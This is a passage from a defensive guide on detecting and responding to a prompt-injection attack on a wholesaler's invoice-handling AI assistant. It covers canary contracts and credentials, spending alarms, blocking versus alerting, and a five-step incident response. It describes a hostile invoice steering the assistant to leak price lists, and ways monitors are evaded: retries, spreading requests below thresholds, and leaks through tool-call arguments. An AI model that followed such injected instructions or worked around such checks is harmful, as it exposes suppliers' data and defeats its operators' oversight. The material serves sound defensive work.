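Dragos used canary tokens to find thieves at inference providers, but a company can also plant them in its own systems. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the classic kinds as fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The wholesaler could add a contract for a pallet supplier that doesn't exist. No real invoice from that supplier will arrive, so the assistant has no reason to open the contract. If the hostile invoice made the assistant search for all pallet contracts, the results would include the fake one, and the contract store could raise an alarm before the assistant sent its reply.

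A backup program, or an employee comparing pallet prices, would also find the fake contract. The alarm should therefore go off only when the contract is opened with the assistant's token, and the buyers need to know which contract to ignore. A thief who asked for one named competitor's prices would not trigger the alarm.

Some canary files raise the alarm by contacting a server when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) warns that this fails if the thief is offline or a service removes the file's active parts. LLM-based applications usually remove those parts because they extract the plain text. An alarm in the contract store avoids this weakness.

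A defender can also plant fake credentials in the context window and watch for them in the model's answers. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies this method but excludes credentials leaked through the arguments of a tool call. The wholesaler's assistant passes the text of its replies as such an argument, so the wholesaler would also have to search outgoing mail.

Spending alarms are simpler. The assistant makes about 400 model requests a day, so the wholesaler could set an alarm at 800. The thieves who used Permiso's planted key averaged about 26 requests a minute and would have reached that limit in about half an hour. The count has to come from the provider, not the company's gateway. Zhang and colleagues also list sudden bursts of tool calls and the use of expensive tools as signs of an attack, and an alarm can count those too.

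A backlog of invoices or a bug that repeats failed requests would set off the same alarm. Thieves who spread their requests over many keys could stay below its threshold, and the hostile invoice would too. These estimates come from arithmetic rather than a measured detection rate, but the alarm takes almost no effort to set up.

### Blocking before the action or alerting afterwards

Blocking and alerting suit different actions. A check that blocks an action has to work within seconds, using only the record so far, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. An alert can wait until the task has ended and use the whole record, as Zavrak's detector does. Its false alarms take up only an analyst's time, but data may already be lost by the time the alert is raised.

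The wholesaler should therefore hold outgoing mail that breaks the sequence rule, because nobody can take back a sent price list. An unusual search can just raise an alert, as long as the results stay inside the company. The same detector can be used for both blocking and alerts. The first pass of Anthropic's checker flags 8.5% of harmless actions, which would make it a poor basis for blocking, but an analyst could use its flags to decide which sessions to read first.

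Even a low false positive rate adds up over a long task. If an agent makes 50 calls that need checking, and the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. Anthropic deals with this by telling the agent why a call was blocked and letting it try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the session stops and a person takes over.

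Retries also help an attacker. If the checker misses 5.7% of attempts to send data out, and the attempts are independent, a hijacked agent that tries three times has a 16% chance of succeeding. For an application that handles strangers' mail, it is safer to stop the agent the first time the checker blocks it, and a clerk can deal with the few invoices this affects.

### The first response to an alarm

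Suppose the sequence rule has held back the assistant's reply to supplier 44. The wholesaler doesn't yet know whether the cause is a hostile email, a tampered connector or a stolen token, so its first steps have to work for all three.

1. **Stop the session.** The administrator halts the task and prevents new ones from starting, because the next invoice may contain the same text. The machine should stay intact as evidence.
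2. **Revoke the tokens.** This covers all three access tokens and any refresh tokens. If someone may have broken into the gateway or a connector, the model API key has to go too. Clerks can process invoices by hand in the meantime.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The administrator copies the prompts, tool calls and records of the connected systems to a place the assistant can't change. The copy should include the original email and its PDF, which the next step removes.
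4. **Remove the poisoned content and memory.** The email has to leave the mailbox, along with any copy in a document store that the assistant searches. Notes that the assistant saved during the task must go as well. If the cause was a tampered package, the company should rebuild the machine from a known safe version.
5. **Find other sessions that read it.** The investigator searches the logs for the email's identifier and for a fingerprint of the hidden paragraph, which may also appear in other suppliers' invoices. Each task that read the text needs its own check of what it sent, changed and saved.

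The order matters most for the second and third steps. Copying logs can take hours, and a thief with a working token could use that time to read the rest of the mailbox. Deleting the email before copying it would also be a mistake, because the investigator will search for its hidden text in the fifth step.

That search may turn up an earlier task in which the reply did go out. The wholesaler would then have to notify the suppliers whose prices it disclosed. It should issue new tokens only after it has found the cause, and give them narrower permissions than before.
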